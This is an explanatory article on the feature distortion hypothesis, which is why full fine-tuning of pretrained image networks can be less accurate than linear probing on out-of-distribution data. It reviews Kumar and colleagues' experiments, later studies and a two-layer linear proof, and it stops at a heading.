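# Feature distortion as an explanation for why fine-tuning loses accuracy on unfamiliar data

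## What do fine-tuning and linear probing change in a pretrained network?

Fine-tuning adapts a neural network to a new task. The network first learns from a large, general dataset (pretraining), then continues training on a smaller dataset for that task. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, describe this two-stage recipe as central to modern machine learning and add that the theory behind it is still limited.

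Feature distortion is a proposed explanation for why a fully fine-tuned network can be more accurate than one whose pretrained layers stayed frozen when new data resemble the fine-tuning data, but less accurate when they don't. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, combining a proof about a very simple network with experiments on real ones.

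For example, a classifier might be trained on labelled satellite images from North America and then used in Africa. Kumar and colleagues tested a similar case with the Functional Map of the World, a public collection of satellite images to be sorted into 62 kinds of land or building use, such as "hospital" and "impoverished settlement". They trained on around 20,000 North American images and tested on images from Africa and Europe. This mismatch is realistic because labelled data from field measurements often underrepresent Africa. *MMEarth-Bench* (Gordon, Belongie and colleagues, 2026), a set of five environmental prediction tasks, uses Africa as its test region for that reason.

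### Feature extractor and head

An image classifier is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer below, combines them using adjustable numbers called weights, and passes a new list up. All the layers below the last one make up the feature extractor, and the list that comes out of it for a given image is that image's features. The last layer is the head. For each category it multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the results, and the category with the highest total is the prediction. For a single output the whole network is

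$$f(x) = v^\top g_B(x),$$

where $x$ is the image, $g_B(x)$ its features, $B$ the weights of the feature extractor and $v$ the weights of the head.

The head is much smaller than the feature extractor. In *Transfer learning & fine-tuning*, a guide to the Keras software library, fchollet (2020) builds a classifier of cats and dogs on a pretrained image network that produces 2,048 features per picture. The head has 2,049 weights, and the feature extractor has about 20.9 million.

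Pretraining produces the feature extractor. It needs a lot of data but not necessarily labels. One common method trains the network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture. Pretraining raises accuracy above what the small dataset alone would give. Pretraining a standard image network on unlabelled photographs raises its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten categories, from 94% to 98%, according to figures that Kumar and colleagues cite. In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, Howard and Ruder (2018) found that a pretrained network fine-tuned on 100 labelled film reviews matched a network trained from scratch on ten times as many.

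Pretraining has a second benefit in the satellite case. Unlabelled satellite images are available for every continent, so a network pretrained on them can produce useful features for an African hospital even though nobody has labelled one. The whole argument about distortion depends on this benefit.

The head, by contrast, usually has to be replaced for a new task, because its outputs correspond to the old task's categories. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, adapted a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories to detect 20 kinds of object. They replaced its 1,000-way output layer with a 21-way layer that had random weights and an extra output for "background". New heads are also commonly initialized to zero. Either way, fine-tuning begins with millions of weights that encode a great deal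 about images, underneath a few thousand that encode nothing. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) identifies this mixture of pretrained and random weights as a regime that existing theoretical results do not directly cover.

### Two ways to train on the new task

Both methods use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error on the training examples. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. The methods differ in which weights they update.

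Linear probing (LP) trains the head and leaves the feature extractor frozen. It takes little compute because each image has to pass through the frozen layers only once, and researchers often use it to quickly gauge how good a set of features is. Its weakness is that the head can use only the features the frozen extractor already produces. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) compared several ways of adapting a pretrained network to medical images, and linear probing had the lowest validation score, 59.5% on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

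Full fine-tuning (FT) trains the head and the feature extractor together. The feature extractor starts from its pretrained weights, and the head starts from random weights unless stated otherwise.

Linear probing leaves the network's features for an image of an African hospital unchanged and alters only the weights that turn those features into a prediction. Full fine-tuning may change the features themselves. Those changes are driven entirely by errors on North American images, and training doesn't measure how they affect images from elsewhere.

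### Two accuracies that can part ways

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on examples that the network did not train on but that come from the same source as the fine-tuning data, here North American images. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on the same task with examples from a different source, here classifying African images into the same 62 categories.

Accuracy is usually lower on unfamiliar data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts between training and test data, reports a satellite image classifier that got 55.3% of images right in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, although its training data included some African images, though not many. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) used the same data and also found that accuracy was generally lowest in Africa.

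The main finding of *Accuracy on the Line* is that, across many models, those that do better on familiar data also tend to do better on unfamiliar data. It was therefore surprising that full fine-tuning, averaged over ten distribution shifts, was about two points more accurate than linear probing on familiar data but about seven points less accurate on unfamiliar data.

Adapting a network's features to North American images can raise its accuracy there and lower it on African images, because gradient descent only reduces the error on the training images. A network with millions of weights can fit 20,000 images in an immense number of ways, and two networks that agree on every North American picture can disagree on most African ones. Whether accuracy falls in Africa depends on which of these solutions training reaches, and that depends on the network's starting weights and how they changed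 during training.

Fine-tuning could reduce accuracy on unfamiliar data in more than one way. Suppose hospitals in North America nearly always sit beside large car parks. Fine-tuning on North American images could strengthen the features that respond to car parks, so that the network gains accuracy there but fails on hospitals without them. Fine-tuning could also degrade the features of African images directly. Gordon and colleagues fine-tuned eight pretrained models on data from everywhere except Africa, and on four of the five tasks the models did clearly worse on Africa than on held-out tiles from the rest of the world. They suggest that fine-tuning may have erased some of what pretraining had encoded about the continent, but they did not isolate this effect, and a network with no pretraining ranked fourth of ten on the African test.

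Feature distortion is neither of these. It needs no misleading cue, and the African features need not get any worse.

### Inside and outside the span of the training data

The argument for distortion depends on the training span, which is the set of all inputs one can build by scaling the training inputs and adding them together.

Suppose each input is a point on a sheet of paper, with horizontal coordinate $x_1$ and vertical coordinate $x_2$, and the correct answer is $4x_1 + 3x_2$. Suppose also that every training input lies on the horizontal axis, such as (1, 0), (2, 0) and (5, 0), with answers 4, 8 and 20. Scaling and adding these points gives only points on the axis, so the axis is the training span. The point (1, 1) lies outside it. This point is the sum of (1, 0), which lies along the axis, and (0, 1), which is at right angles to it, and no training input has a component in that second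 direction.

A learner can find the 4 from such data but not the 3, because every rule of the form $4x_1 + cx_2$ fits the training data perfectly. At the point (1, 1), the correct answer is 7, but the rule with $c = 0$ gives 4 and the rule with $c = -3$ gives 1. More data along the axis would not help.

Pretraining can supply information that the training data lacks. Suppose it has produced a single feature, $0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2$, which has the two coordinates in the right proportion, so the head is one multiplier, $v$. A linear probe needs $0.8v = 4$ to fit the training data, so $v = 5$ and the vertical coefficient is $5 \times 0.6 = 3$. The probe is right everywhere on the sheet, although it trained only on the axis. Full fine-tuning can also reach the horizontal coefficient of 4 by changing both the 0.8 and $v$, but then the vertical coefficient may not be 3.

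Kumar and colleagues draw essentially this picture and then prove a version of it with many more dimensions. They give the example of inputs with 10,000 coordinates, training data that span 5,000 dimensions, and 100 features.

The idea of a span applies only loosely to photographs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and 20,000 training images can span at most 20,000 directions, so in raw pixels even a new picture of Ohio lies partly outside the span. The theory's comparison of the two methods assumes that all the familiar data lie within a limited set of directions, which the training examples cover, and that unfamiliar data lie partly outside it. Treating North American satellite images as the familiar data and African ones as the unfamiliar data is an analogy, though a reasonable one.

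### The claim

According to the feature distortion hypothesis, full fine-tuning from an untrained head changes the head and the features at the same time, and it changes the features of inputs like the training data more than those of unfamiliar inputs. The head learns weights that suit the changed features. On this account, those weights give wrong answers when applied to features that changed less, so the network is less accurate on unfamiliar data than a linear probe on the original features.

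The hypothesis applies when the pretrained features are good and the unfamiliar data are very different from the training data. If either condition fails, Kumar and colleagues expect that full fine-tuning can be more accurate than linear probing on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

Later authors often treat the distortion explanation as settled. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) compared the two methods on pretrained models of brain recordings and found full fine-tuning less accurate than the frozen probe in 28 of 109 conditions. Fine-tuning was less accurate in 19 of 24 conditions for a model called EEGPT, but more accurate in 19 of 25 for another, CBraMod. The paper credits the 2022 work with identifying the mechanism, but its own evidence is accuracy. Distortion predicts a drop in accuracy, but forgetting or plain overfitting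 would also cause one.

Kumar and colleagues measured how far features moved during full fine-tuning on five datasets. On four of them, the features of familiar images moved further than those of unfamiliar images, as the hypothesis requires. On the fifth, a satellite dataset, the features of the unfamiliar African and European images moved somewhat further than those of the familiar North American ones.

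### What practitioners already did

People were protecting pretrained weights during fine-tuning long before 2022. Girshick and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth of its pretraining value to avoid "clobbering the initialization". Howard and Ruder gave each layer a learning rate 2.6 times smaller than that of the layer above it, and unfroze the network gradually, starting from the last layer. fchollet advises training the new layers to convergence on top of a frozen network before unfreezing it, and warns that training pretrained layers alongside randomly initialised ones "will destroy your pre-trained features".

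They worried that fine-tuning would erase what pretraining had taught, and they wanted better accuracy on the task or less overfitting to a small dataset. Howard and Ruder call the danger catastrophic forgetting. The 2022 claim is narrower: the problem is that features change unevenly across inputs. If every input's features changed in the same way, the head could change to match. In the simple network of the 2022 proof, the distortion occurs even with an infinitesimally small learning rate, so small steps alone would not prevent it.

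The 2022 paper recommends training the head first and then the whole network when a model will face unfamiliar data, but this method already existed. *Partial transfusion* (Kanavati and Tsuneki, 2021) used it on medical images, training the head until it stopped improving and then the whole network at a learning rate a hundred times smaller. For one dataset, the networks were tested on tissue slides from hospitals that were absent from the training data. But none of the paper's five methods fine-tuned the whole pretrained network without the head-first stage, so we can't tell from the results whether that stage helped at the new hospitals.

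## How much accuracy does full fine-tuning lose on unfamiliar data?

The two-point gain and seven-point loss that Kumar and colleagues found for full fine-tuning are averages over six training datasets and ten sets of unfamiliar images. Full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% on familiar images and 59.3% on unfamiliar ones, while linear probing averaged 82.9% and 66.2%. Linear probing was more accurate on eight of the ten unfamiliar sets, but the gap varied widely, from 24 points better on one set to almost 10 points worse on another.

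### How the comparison worked

The experiments used networks with three kinds of pretraining. For the satellite images, the network was MoCo-TP, which had learned from unlabelled satellite images. For the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and two datasets built from ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 categories), it was MoCo-v2, which had learned from ImageNet photographs without their labels. The other two datasets used CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from pictures and their captions on the web. Most of the networks were ResNet-50s, a standard design, but the one for ImageNet itself was a CLIP vision transformer called ViT-B/16.

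For full fine-tuning, they tried six learning rates with three random seeds each, and picked the learning rate and stopping point with the highest accuracy on held-out familiar images. For linear probing, they tuned a penalty on large weights in the same way. They didn't use unfamiliar images for any of these choices. Someone who will use a classifier in Africa but has no labelled African images would also have to tune it without them.

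Linear probing would look good by comparison if full fine-tuning were run badly, so the researchers checked their fine-tuning runs. Full fine-tuning beat training from scratch on every dataset and matched published figures where they existed. On Living-17, a set of animal photographs, it classified 77.8% of the unfamiliar images correctly, against 58.2% for a network trained from scratch for 15 times as long.

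### Ten gaps, three of them large

The test sets differ from the training data in a wide variety of ways. In Living-17, a network might learn "bear" from black bears and sloth bears and then be tested on brown bears and polar bears. Entity-30 has the same design, with 30 broader categories such as "fruit" and "insect". STL is another collection of photographs that shares nine of CIFAR-10's ten categories. CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 are attempts to collect new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by nearly the same procedure. ImageNet-R has drawings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects, ImageNet-Sketch has sketches, and ImageNet-A has photographs that classifiers tend to misclassify. For DomainNet, the networks trained on sketches and were tested on photographs, paintings and clip art of the same things.

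The gap below is linear probing's accuracy minus full fine-tuning's, so a positive number means linear probing did better. The last column gives the gap from a second comparison, in which the settings for both methods were chosen using the unfamiliar images.

| Training data → unfamiliar test data | Pretraining | FT (%) | LP (%) | Gap | Gap when tuned on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
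| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1 | MoCo-v2 | 92.3 | 82.7 | −9.6 | −9.6 |
| ImageNet → ImageNetV2 | CLIP | 71.5 | 69.7 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Entity-30 | MoCo-v2 | 60.7 | 63.2 | +2.5 | +5.1 |
| CIFAR-10 → STL | MoCo-v2 | 82.4 | 85.1 | +2.7 | +0.6 |
| Living-17 | MoCo-v2 | 77.8 | 82.2 | +4.4 | +3.8 |
| Satellite images: North America → Africa and Europe | MoCo-TP | 32.0 | 36.6 | +4.6 | −3.1 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-Sketch | CLIP | 40.5 | 46.4 | +5.9 | +5.9 |
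| ImageNet → ImageNet-A | CLIP | 27.8 | 45.7 | +17.9 | +18.3 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-R | CLIP | 52.4 | 70.6 | +18.2 | +18.5 |
| DomainNet: sketches → other images | CLIP | 55.5 | 79.7 | +24.2 | +20.5 |
| Average | | 59.3 | 66.2 | +6.9 | +5.8 |

The average gap of about seven points doesn't describe any one of the ten cases well. DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A account for 60 of the 69 points in total, and the median gap is 4.5 points. Without those three sets, the average falls to 1.2 points, although CIFAR-10.1 lowers that figure a lot.

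All three large gaps come from CLIP weights. Two of them, on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, come from the same classifier trained on ImageNet. Kumar and colleagues ran each ImageNet configuration only once, so one unlucky run would affect both rows.

DomainNet is also the only one of the six training datasets where full fine-tuning did worse on familiar data, with 84.5% against 89.4% on new sketches. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the training set, at around 20,000 images, was too small. That isn't very convincing, because the satellite training set was about the same size, had more categories, and still gave full fine-tuning a lead of 7.4 points on familiar data. They also cite earlier work in which full fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 examples per category, and DomainNet has about 500. Something else probably went wrong with this run. So DomainNet's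 gap, the largest of the ten, is not an example of gaining accuracy on familiar data while losing it on unfamiliar data.

On DomainNet, the linear probe trained only on sketches but got 87.2% of real photographs right, almost the same as its 89.4% on sketches. CLIP's pretraining included a wide range of photographs, so the frozen features probably already put a photograph of an apple near a sketch of one. The fully fine-tuned network got 55.3% of the photographs right. The gap between the two methods was smaller for paintings (74.5% for the linear probe, 50.3% for full fine-tuning) and clip art (77.3% and 60.9%).

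### When full fine-tuning does better

The distortion hypothesis requires a large shift, but CIFAR-10.1 has what its makers called "a minute distributional shift". Full fine-tuning scored 92.3% there, and linear probing scored 82.7%. With the same training dataset, linear probing leads by 2.7 points on STL, so changing only the test images can change which method is more accurate.

To check the other condition, good pretrained features, Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living-17 experiment with MoCo-v1, an older network that was 10 points less accurate on ImageNet. In the appendix they ran Living-17 with two CLIP networks as well, which makes it the one dataset with results for four different starting points:

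| Pretrained network | FT, familiar (%) | LP, familiar (%) | FT, unfamiliar (%) | LP, unfamiliar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v1 | 96 | 92 | 71 | 66 |
| MoCo-v2 | 97.1 | 96.5 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 67.3 | 78.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 97.8 | 97.5 | 81.5 | 87.6 |

Moving from MoCo-v1 to MoCo-v2 raised accuracy on unfamiliar animals by 16 points for the linear probe but only 7 for full fine-tuning, so the linear probe went from less accurate than full fine-tuning to more accurate.

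Kumar and colleagues also conclude that the gap grows as features improve, so their finding should matter more as pretraining gets better. The four networks only partly support this. The CLIP vision transformer had the most accurate probe (87.6%), but the CLIP ResNet-50 had the largest gap (11.3 points), even though its probe was less accurate than MoCo-v2's. Only one of the four networks has weak features, so it's hard to say how good features must be before a probe beats full fine-tuning.

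It is also hard to know in advance whether a network's features are good enough. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) tested linear probes on many layers of pretrained vision transformers and found that features from the final layers get worse as the new task's data differ more from the pretraining data, while features from intermediate layers degrade less. A network can therefore have good features for one dataset and poor ones for another, and their quality may depend on which layer you probe.

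### What if you stop earlier?

Choosing a better stopping point for full fine-tuning did not close its gap with linear probing on unfamiliar images. Kumar and colleagues used accuracy on those images to choose full fine-tuning's learning rate and stopping point, and linear probing's penalty. This requires labelled unfamiliar data, but it gives full fine-tuning its best chance of avoiding overfitting to the familiar data. Full fine-tuning's average accuracy rose from 59.3% to 61.3%, while linear probing's rose from 66.2% to 67.1%.

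Stopping earlier doesn't close the average gap, but the satellite result reversed. Full fine-tuning rose from 32.0% to 40.2% on African and European images, while linear probing got 37.1%. At some point in the sweep, a fully fine-tuned network was therefore more accurate on the unfamiliar continents than any probe, but accuracy on North American images didn't help identify it. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that full fine-tuning outperforms linear probing "at no point in the fine-tuning process".

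The satellite result may not contradict the theory, because the theory only covers good features, and Kumar and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that the satellite features may not be good. But then the satellite images can't count as one of the eight wins for linear probing either.

This second comparison depends even more on the three CLIP results, which account for 57 of the 58 summed points. The other seven gaps nearly cancel out. If we also leave out CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, where the hypothesis predicts no loss, the remaining five sets have an average gap of about 2.4 points.

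### Effective robustness

Because accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data tends to rise together, a raw score on unfamiliar images mixes two things: how good the model is in general, and how well it copes with the change. Effective robustness is an attempt to separate them. It is the model's accuracy on unfamiliar data minus the accuracy you would expect from its performance on familiar data:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{out}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{in}}(f)).$$

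Here $\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{out}}$ are the two accuracies of model $f$, and $\beta$ is a trend line through the results of many ordinary models. The trend is nearly straight if each accuracy $\alpha$ is rescaled to $\log(\alpha/(1-\alpha))$.

*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) gives the line relating ordinary models' accuracy on CIFAR-10 to their accuracy on CIFAR-10.1. On the rescaled accuracies, it has a slope of 0.8318 and an intercept of −0.4736. Kumar and colleagues' fully fine-tuned network got 97.3% on CIFAR-10. An ordinary model with that score would get 92.5% on CIFAR-10.1, and the network got 92.3%. Their linear probe got 91.8% on CIFAR-10, which corresponds to 82.3% on CIFAR-10.1, and it got 82.7%. Both methods are almost exactly on the line, so the gap between them on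 CIFAR-10.1 isn't evidence that either handles the shift unusually well or badly. Linear probing did 9.6 points worse than full fine-tuning there because it was already 5.5 points worse on CIFAR-10, and both methods' error rates more than doubled on the harder set.

When the shift is larger, full fine-tuning can do worse than the probe. The clearest case is the CLIP ResNet-50 on Living-17, where both methods got 94.7% on familiar animals, but on unfamiliar ones the probe got 78.6% and the fully fine-tuned network got 67.3%. Since the two models tie on familiar data, general ability can't explain the 11-point difference. Kumar and colleagues also compared two fine-tuned networks that both got 97.2% on CIFAR-10. The one trained with ordinary full fine-tuning got 81.8% on STL, and the one whose head they had trained first got 90.2%.

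Kumar and colleagues point out that high effective robustness isn't a goal in itself. A model can achieve it by doing badly on familiar data and no better than its rivals on unfamiliar data.

Andreassen and colleagues found a related effect independently and slightly earlier. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and measured effective robustness after every pass through the training data. It rose at first and peaked partway through training. By the end, it had disappeared on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects from unusual viewpoints. Networks that started from random weights never had much effective robustness. When its effective robustness peaked, the best network correctly classified 10% of the ImageNet images that every model in a large comparison group got wrong.

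This finding is milder than the 2022 one, because the networks' accuracy on unfamiliar data kept rising during fine-tuning, only more slowly than the trend would suggest. It may also be a different phenomenon. In the same study, a CLIP model with no training on ImageNet had high effective robustness on ImageNetV2, but a linear probe on CLIP had none. The probe's features were frozen, so changes to the features didn't cause that loss.

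They also tried to keep the robustness and failed. One attempt mixed the old pretraining images into the new training data. After learning CIFAR-10, a network trained this way had 63% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 39% without the old images and 69% before fine-tuning, but its effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1 was no better. Another attempt kept the pretrained head instead of starting with a new one, by matching CIFAR-10's categories to ImageNet's. That made no significant difference either. A head that already fits the features is supposed to prevent distortion, so this is weak evidence against distortion as a general explanation. It is weak because the distortion hypothesis predicts no loss on CIFAR-10.1.

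### What the design leaves open

In most of the ten tests, the pretraining data included images similar to the unfamiliar ones. MoCo-v2 was pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs, which include the kinds of animal that Living-17 holds back for testing. MoCo-TP was pretrained on unlabelled images from the same satellite collection used to test it. CLIP's pretraining data included both photographs and sketches.

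Kumar and colleagues deliberately chose the networks this way because good features are a condition of the hypothesis. They expect that full fine-tuning might have done better on the satellite images if they had used a network pretrained on ImageNet. Their choice is legitimate for testing the hypothesis, but it means that linear probing's win rate of eight out of ten applies when someone has picked a suitable pretrained network. A practitioner who takes whatever network is available may see a lower rate.

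The ImageNet experiments took more compute than the others, so Kumar and colleagues tried three learning rates instead of six and one seed instead of three. Four of the ten results depend on these experiments, including two of the three large ones. Kumar and colleagues report that the comparison wasn't very sensitive to the learning rate within the range they tried (0.0001 to 0.001 for full fine-tuning).

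Another difference on ImageNet was that full fine-tuning used randomly cropped and flipped images, which is standard practice, while linear probing used plain ones. Cropping and flipping could in principle have hurt accuracy on unfamiliar images, so Kumar and colleagues also ran full fine-tuning on plain images. Its accuracy fell on both familiar and unfamiliar data, which rules out the augmentation as the cause of the gap.

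Linear probing is more accurate than full fine-tuning on unfamiliar data with both the smallest training set, about 20,000 images, and the largest, over a million, so the gap isn't just due to having too few training images.

### Results on newer models

Full fine-tuning has remained more accurate on familiar data. *GEO-Bench-2* (2025), which tests models for satellite and similar images on 19 datasets, found that accuracy was systematically lower when the pretrained layers stayed frozen.

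The results on unfamiliar data are more mixed. A review of pretrained models for medical images, *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), describes a comparison on UNI, a network pretrained on tissue slides. Frozen and fully fine-tuned versions did about equally well on local data, but a linear probe on the frozen version did better on data from an outside group of patients. That fits the 2022 pattern, but the review concludes that the value of full fine-tuning depends on the task, the amount of labelled data and the test set.

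*Auditing GeoFM Evaluation for Field-Extent Segmentation* (Pant, 2026) compared frozen and fine-tuned networks on marking which pixels of a satellite image lie inside a farm field. Pant trained the networks in one of six countries and tested them in another, for all 30 ordered pairs, with ten seeds for each setting. Both kinds of network had the same small network on top instead of a linear head, so they differed only in whether the pretrained layers changed. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of pixels. One pretrained model, Prithvi, averaged 0.767 frozen and 0.780 fine-tuned. Another, TerraMind, averaged 0.781 both ways.

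Freezing did better only after Pant removed the ten pairs that involve Kenya, where about 0.1% of the pixels are fields. Even then it led by only 0.006 for Prithvi and 0.025 for TerraMind, and Pant calls this analysis exploratory because the decision to drop Kenya came after seeing the results there. A network with no pretraining averaged 0.826 over the 30 pairs and beat everything else. The distortion hypothesis makes no prediction about this task, because the pretrained features were apparently not very good for it and a large geographical shift is not enough for the hypothesis to apply.

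Full fine-tuning can also beat linear probing when the training data include something like the unfamiliar cases. *Stranger Things* (2026) tested DINOv3, a recent image model, on objects in unusual surroundings. A linear probe on the frozen model scored 23.9 points lower on atypical scenes than on typical ones. Adding training images with objects pasted into atypical scenes cut the probe's gap to 6.0 points. With full fine-tuning and similar extra images, the gap was −0.8 points, so atypical scenes were no longer harder. The last two gaps aren't perfectly comparable because the probe's training recipe left out a couple of steps. The frozen features evidently carried some of the bias towards typical scenes, and only full fine-tuning could change them.

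The largest losses since 2022 are again in CLIP models. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a network on one of eight ImageNet variants, including ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch, and measured how its accuracy changed on the other seven. They repeated this for each variant. A ViT-B/16 pretrained on two billion captioned web images averaged 61.5% on the eight sets before fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning lowered its accuracy by an average of 38.1 points, and linear probing lowered it by 2.0. The same architecture pretrained only on ImageNet started at 42.7% and gained 1.3 points from full fine-tuning and 0.7 from linear probing. After full fine-tuning, it was far more accurate on the other sets than the network pretrained on web images.

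Linear probing didn't always lose less accuracy than full fine-tuning in these experiments. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, it lost 11.2 points, compared with 5.2 for full fine-tuning.

The 38-point drop also depends heavily on the optimiser and learning rate. Hwang and colleagues used plain gradient descent with momentum at a learning rate of 0.001. When they switched to AdamW, an optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately, at a rate of 0.00001, the same network lost only 4.8 points. The three large CLIP gaps from 2022 might also have been smaller at lower learning rates. Two of them came from a sweep of three rates, none below 0.0001. Rates for different optimisers aren't directly comparable, so a wider sweep would be needed to settle this.

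The 38-point loss in this benchmark also complicates the distortion account. The networks had already trained on ImageNet and kept the head from that training, so an untrained head can't have caused the loss.

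## Why would fine-tuning harm predictions on inputs it was never trained on?

Gradient descent changes a network only to reduce its errors on the training examples, so it isn't obvious why fine-tuning would systematically change the network's answers on other inputs. Kumar and colleagues explain why with a proof about a two-layer linear network. This network is far simpler than an image classifier, but it has a pretrained feature extractor and a new head, and it is evaluated on inputs that the training data don't cover.

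### A network simple enough to analyse

The network predicts one number from an input $x$ with $d$ coordinates:

$$f(x) = v^\top B x.$$

$B$ is a $k \times d$ weight matrix, so $Bx$ is a list of $k$ features, and the head $v$ has one weight per feature. The two layers multiply to give a single linear rule, $w = B^\top v$, with one coefficient per input coordinate. Different pairs of $B$ and $v$ can give the same rule. For example, doubling $B$ and halving $v$ leaves every prediction the same but changes how the network behaves in further training.

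The correct output for any input $x$, familiar or unfamiliar, is $v_*^\top B_* x$, where $B_*$ is the ideal feature extractor and $v_*$ is the ideal head. Together they give the ideal rule $w_* = B_*^\top v_*$.

Pretraining has produced a feature extractor $B_0$ that is close to $B_*$. Within each matrix, the rows have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. To measure the distance between $B_0$ and $B_*$, Kumar and colleagues rotate one set of features to match the other as closely as possible, then take the largest remaining difference over all inputs of length 1. This distance is at most $\epsilon$. Rotations don't count as errors because a new head can undo them.

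The $n$ training inputs are the rows of a table $X$, and their answers form a list $Y$. The training span $S$ has $m$ dimensions, and $S^\perp$ is the set of inputs at right angles to every training input. Kumar and colleagues assume that $m < d - k$, so the training data leave more directions uncovered than there are features.

Training reduces the squared loss

$$\hat L(v,B) = \|XB^\top v - Y\|^2$$

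by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with steps so small that the weights move along a smooth curve. Linear probing moves only $v$, and full fine-tuning moves both $v$ and $B$. Many pairs of $v$ and $B$ fit the training data perfectly, so which one fine-tuning reaches depends on the whole path from the starting weights.

Kumar and colleagues say there is no known closed-form formula for the weights at time $t$ on this path. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) has since given exact formulas for some two-layer linear networks. These require a particular balance between the two layers at the start and white inputs, which vary equally and independently in every direction. Training data confined to a span can't be white in all $d$ directions. The 2022 proof doesn't need a formula because it uses two facts that hold at every point on the path.

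### Features outside the training span never change

The first fact comes from the gradient of the loss with respect to $B$:

$$\nabla_B \hat L = 2v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X.$$

The last factor is $X$. If $x$ is at right angles to every training input, then $Xx = 0$, so $\nabla_B \hat L\, x = 0$ and the features $Bx$ don't move. At every time $t$ during fine-tuning,

$$B(t)\,x = B_0\,x \quad \text{for all } x \in S^\perp.$$

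Each update adds a linear combination of the training inputs to each row of $B$, so it does not change the features of any input orthogonal to all of them. This holds for any training labels and any head weights.

The network's *predictions* for such an input can still change, because they are $v^\top Bx$ and fine-tuning changes $v$. Most unfamiliar inputs lie partly inside the span and partly outside it. Fine-tuning changes the features of only the inside part, and this causes the distortion.

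### When the head moves, the features must move too

Uneven change would do little harm if the features hardly changed at all. The second fact rules this out when the head has far to go. Write $r = XB^\top v - Y$ for the list of training errors. Under gradient flow, the two layers change at the rates

$$\dot v = -2BX^\top r, \qquad \dot B = -2v\,r^\top X.$$

From these we can work out how fast the products $vv^\top$ and $BB^\top$ change. Both of these are $k \times k$ tables, and their rates of change are the same:

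$$\frac{d}{dt}\,vv^\top = -2\left(BX^\top r\,v^\top + v\,r^\top XB^\top\right) = \frac{d}{dt}\,BB^\top.$$

So the difference $vv^\top - BB^\top$ keeps its starting value throughout training. Kumar and colleagues take this result from *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018). *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) gives a similar short derivation and calls the difference the imbalance of the network.

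With a single feature, the conserved quantity is $v^2$ minus the squared length of $B$, so if fine-tuning increases $v^2$ by 2, it also increases the squared length of $B$ by 2. Because $B$ can't change outside the training span, all of that increase happens inside it.

### A worked example

Suppose inputs have two coordinates and the ideal rule is $x_1 + x_2$, so $w_* = (1, 1)$. There is one feature, and pretraining has got it exactly right: $B_0 = (0.707, 0.707)$, with an ideal head of $v_* = 1.414$. The only training input is $(1, 0)$, with answer 1. (Only one direction is uncovered here, not more than one, but the proof also works when the number of uncovered directions equals the number of features.)

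A linear probe needs $0.707v = 1$, so $v = 1.414$ and the rule is $(1, 1)$. It is right everywhere.

Full fine-tuning starts from $v_0 = 0$. By the first fact, the second weight in $B$ stays at 0.707. By the second fact, $v^2 - b^2$ stays at its starting value of $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$, where $b$ is the first weight in $B$. Training stops when the network fits the training input, at $vb = 1$. Solving the two equations gives $v = 0.884$ and $b = 1.132$. The second coefficient is $0.884 \times 0.707 = 0.625$, so the final rule is about $(1, 0.625)$. It has no error on the training axis and an error of 0.375 on the other.

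From this starting point, fine-tuning can never get both coefficients right at once. To get the second one right, the head would have to reach 1.414. But then $b^2 = 2 + 0.5$, so $b = 1.581$, and the first coefficient would be $1.414 \times 1.581 = 2.24$ instead of 1.

The loss can be much bigger than this. In the earlier example, where the right rule was $4x_1 + 3x_2$ and the pretrained feature was $0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2$, the same calculation gives a coefficient of 1.15 on $x_2$ instead of 3. The head started at 0 and needed to reach 5, but it stopped at 1.92 because the feature had by then grown enough to fit the training data.

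In both examples, fine-tuning harms predictions outside the span only relative to linear probing. It still improves them compared with the untrained head, which predicts zero for everything. The feature's weight on the second coordinate is also exactly as good as it was after pretraining. The error comes from the head, which training fitted to a feature that had grown only on the first coordinate.

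### The proof in three steps

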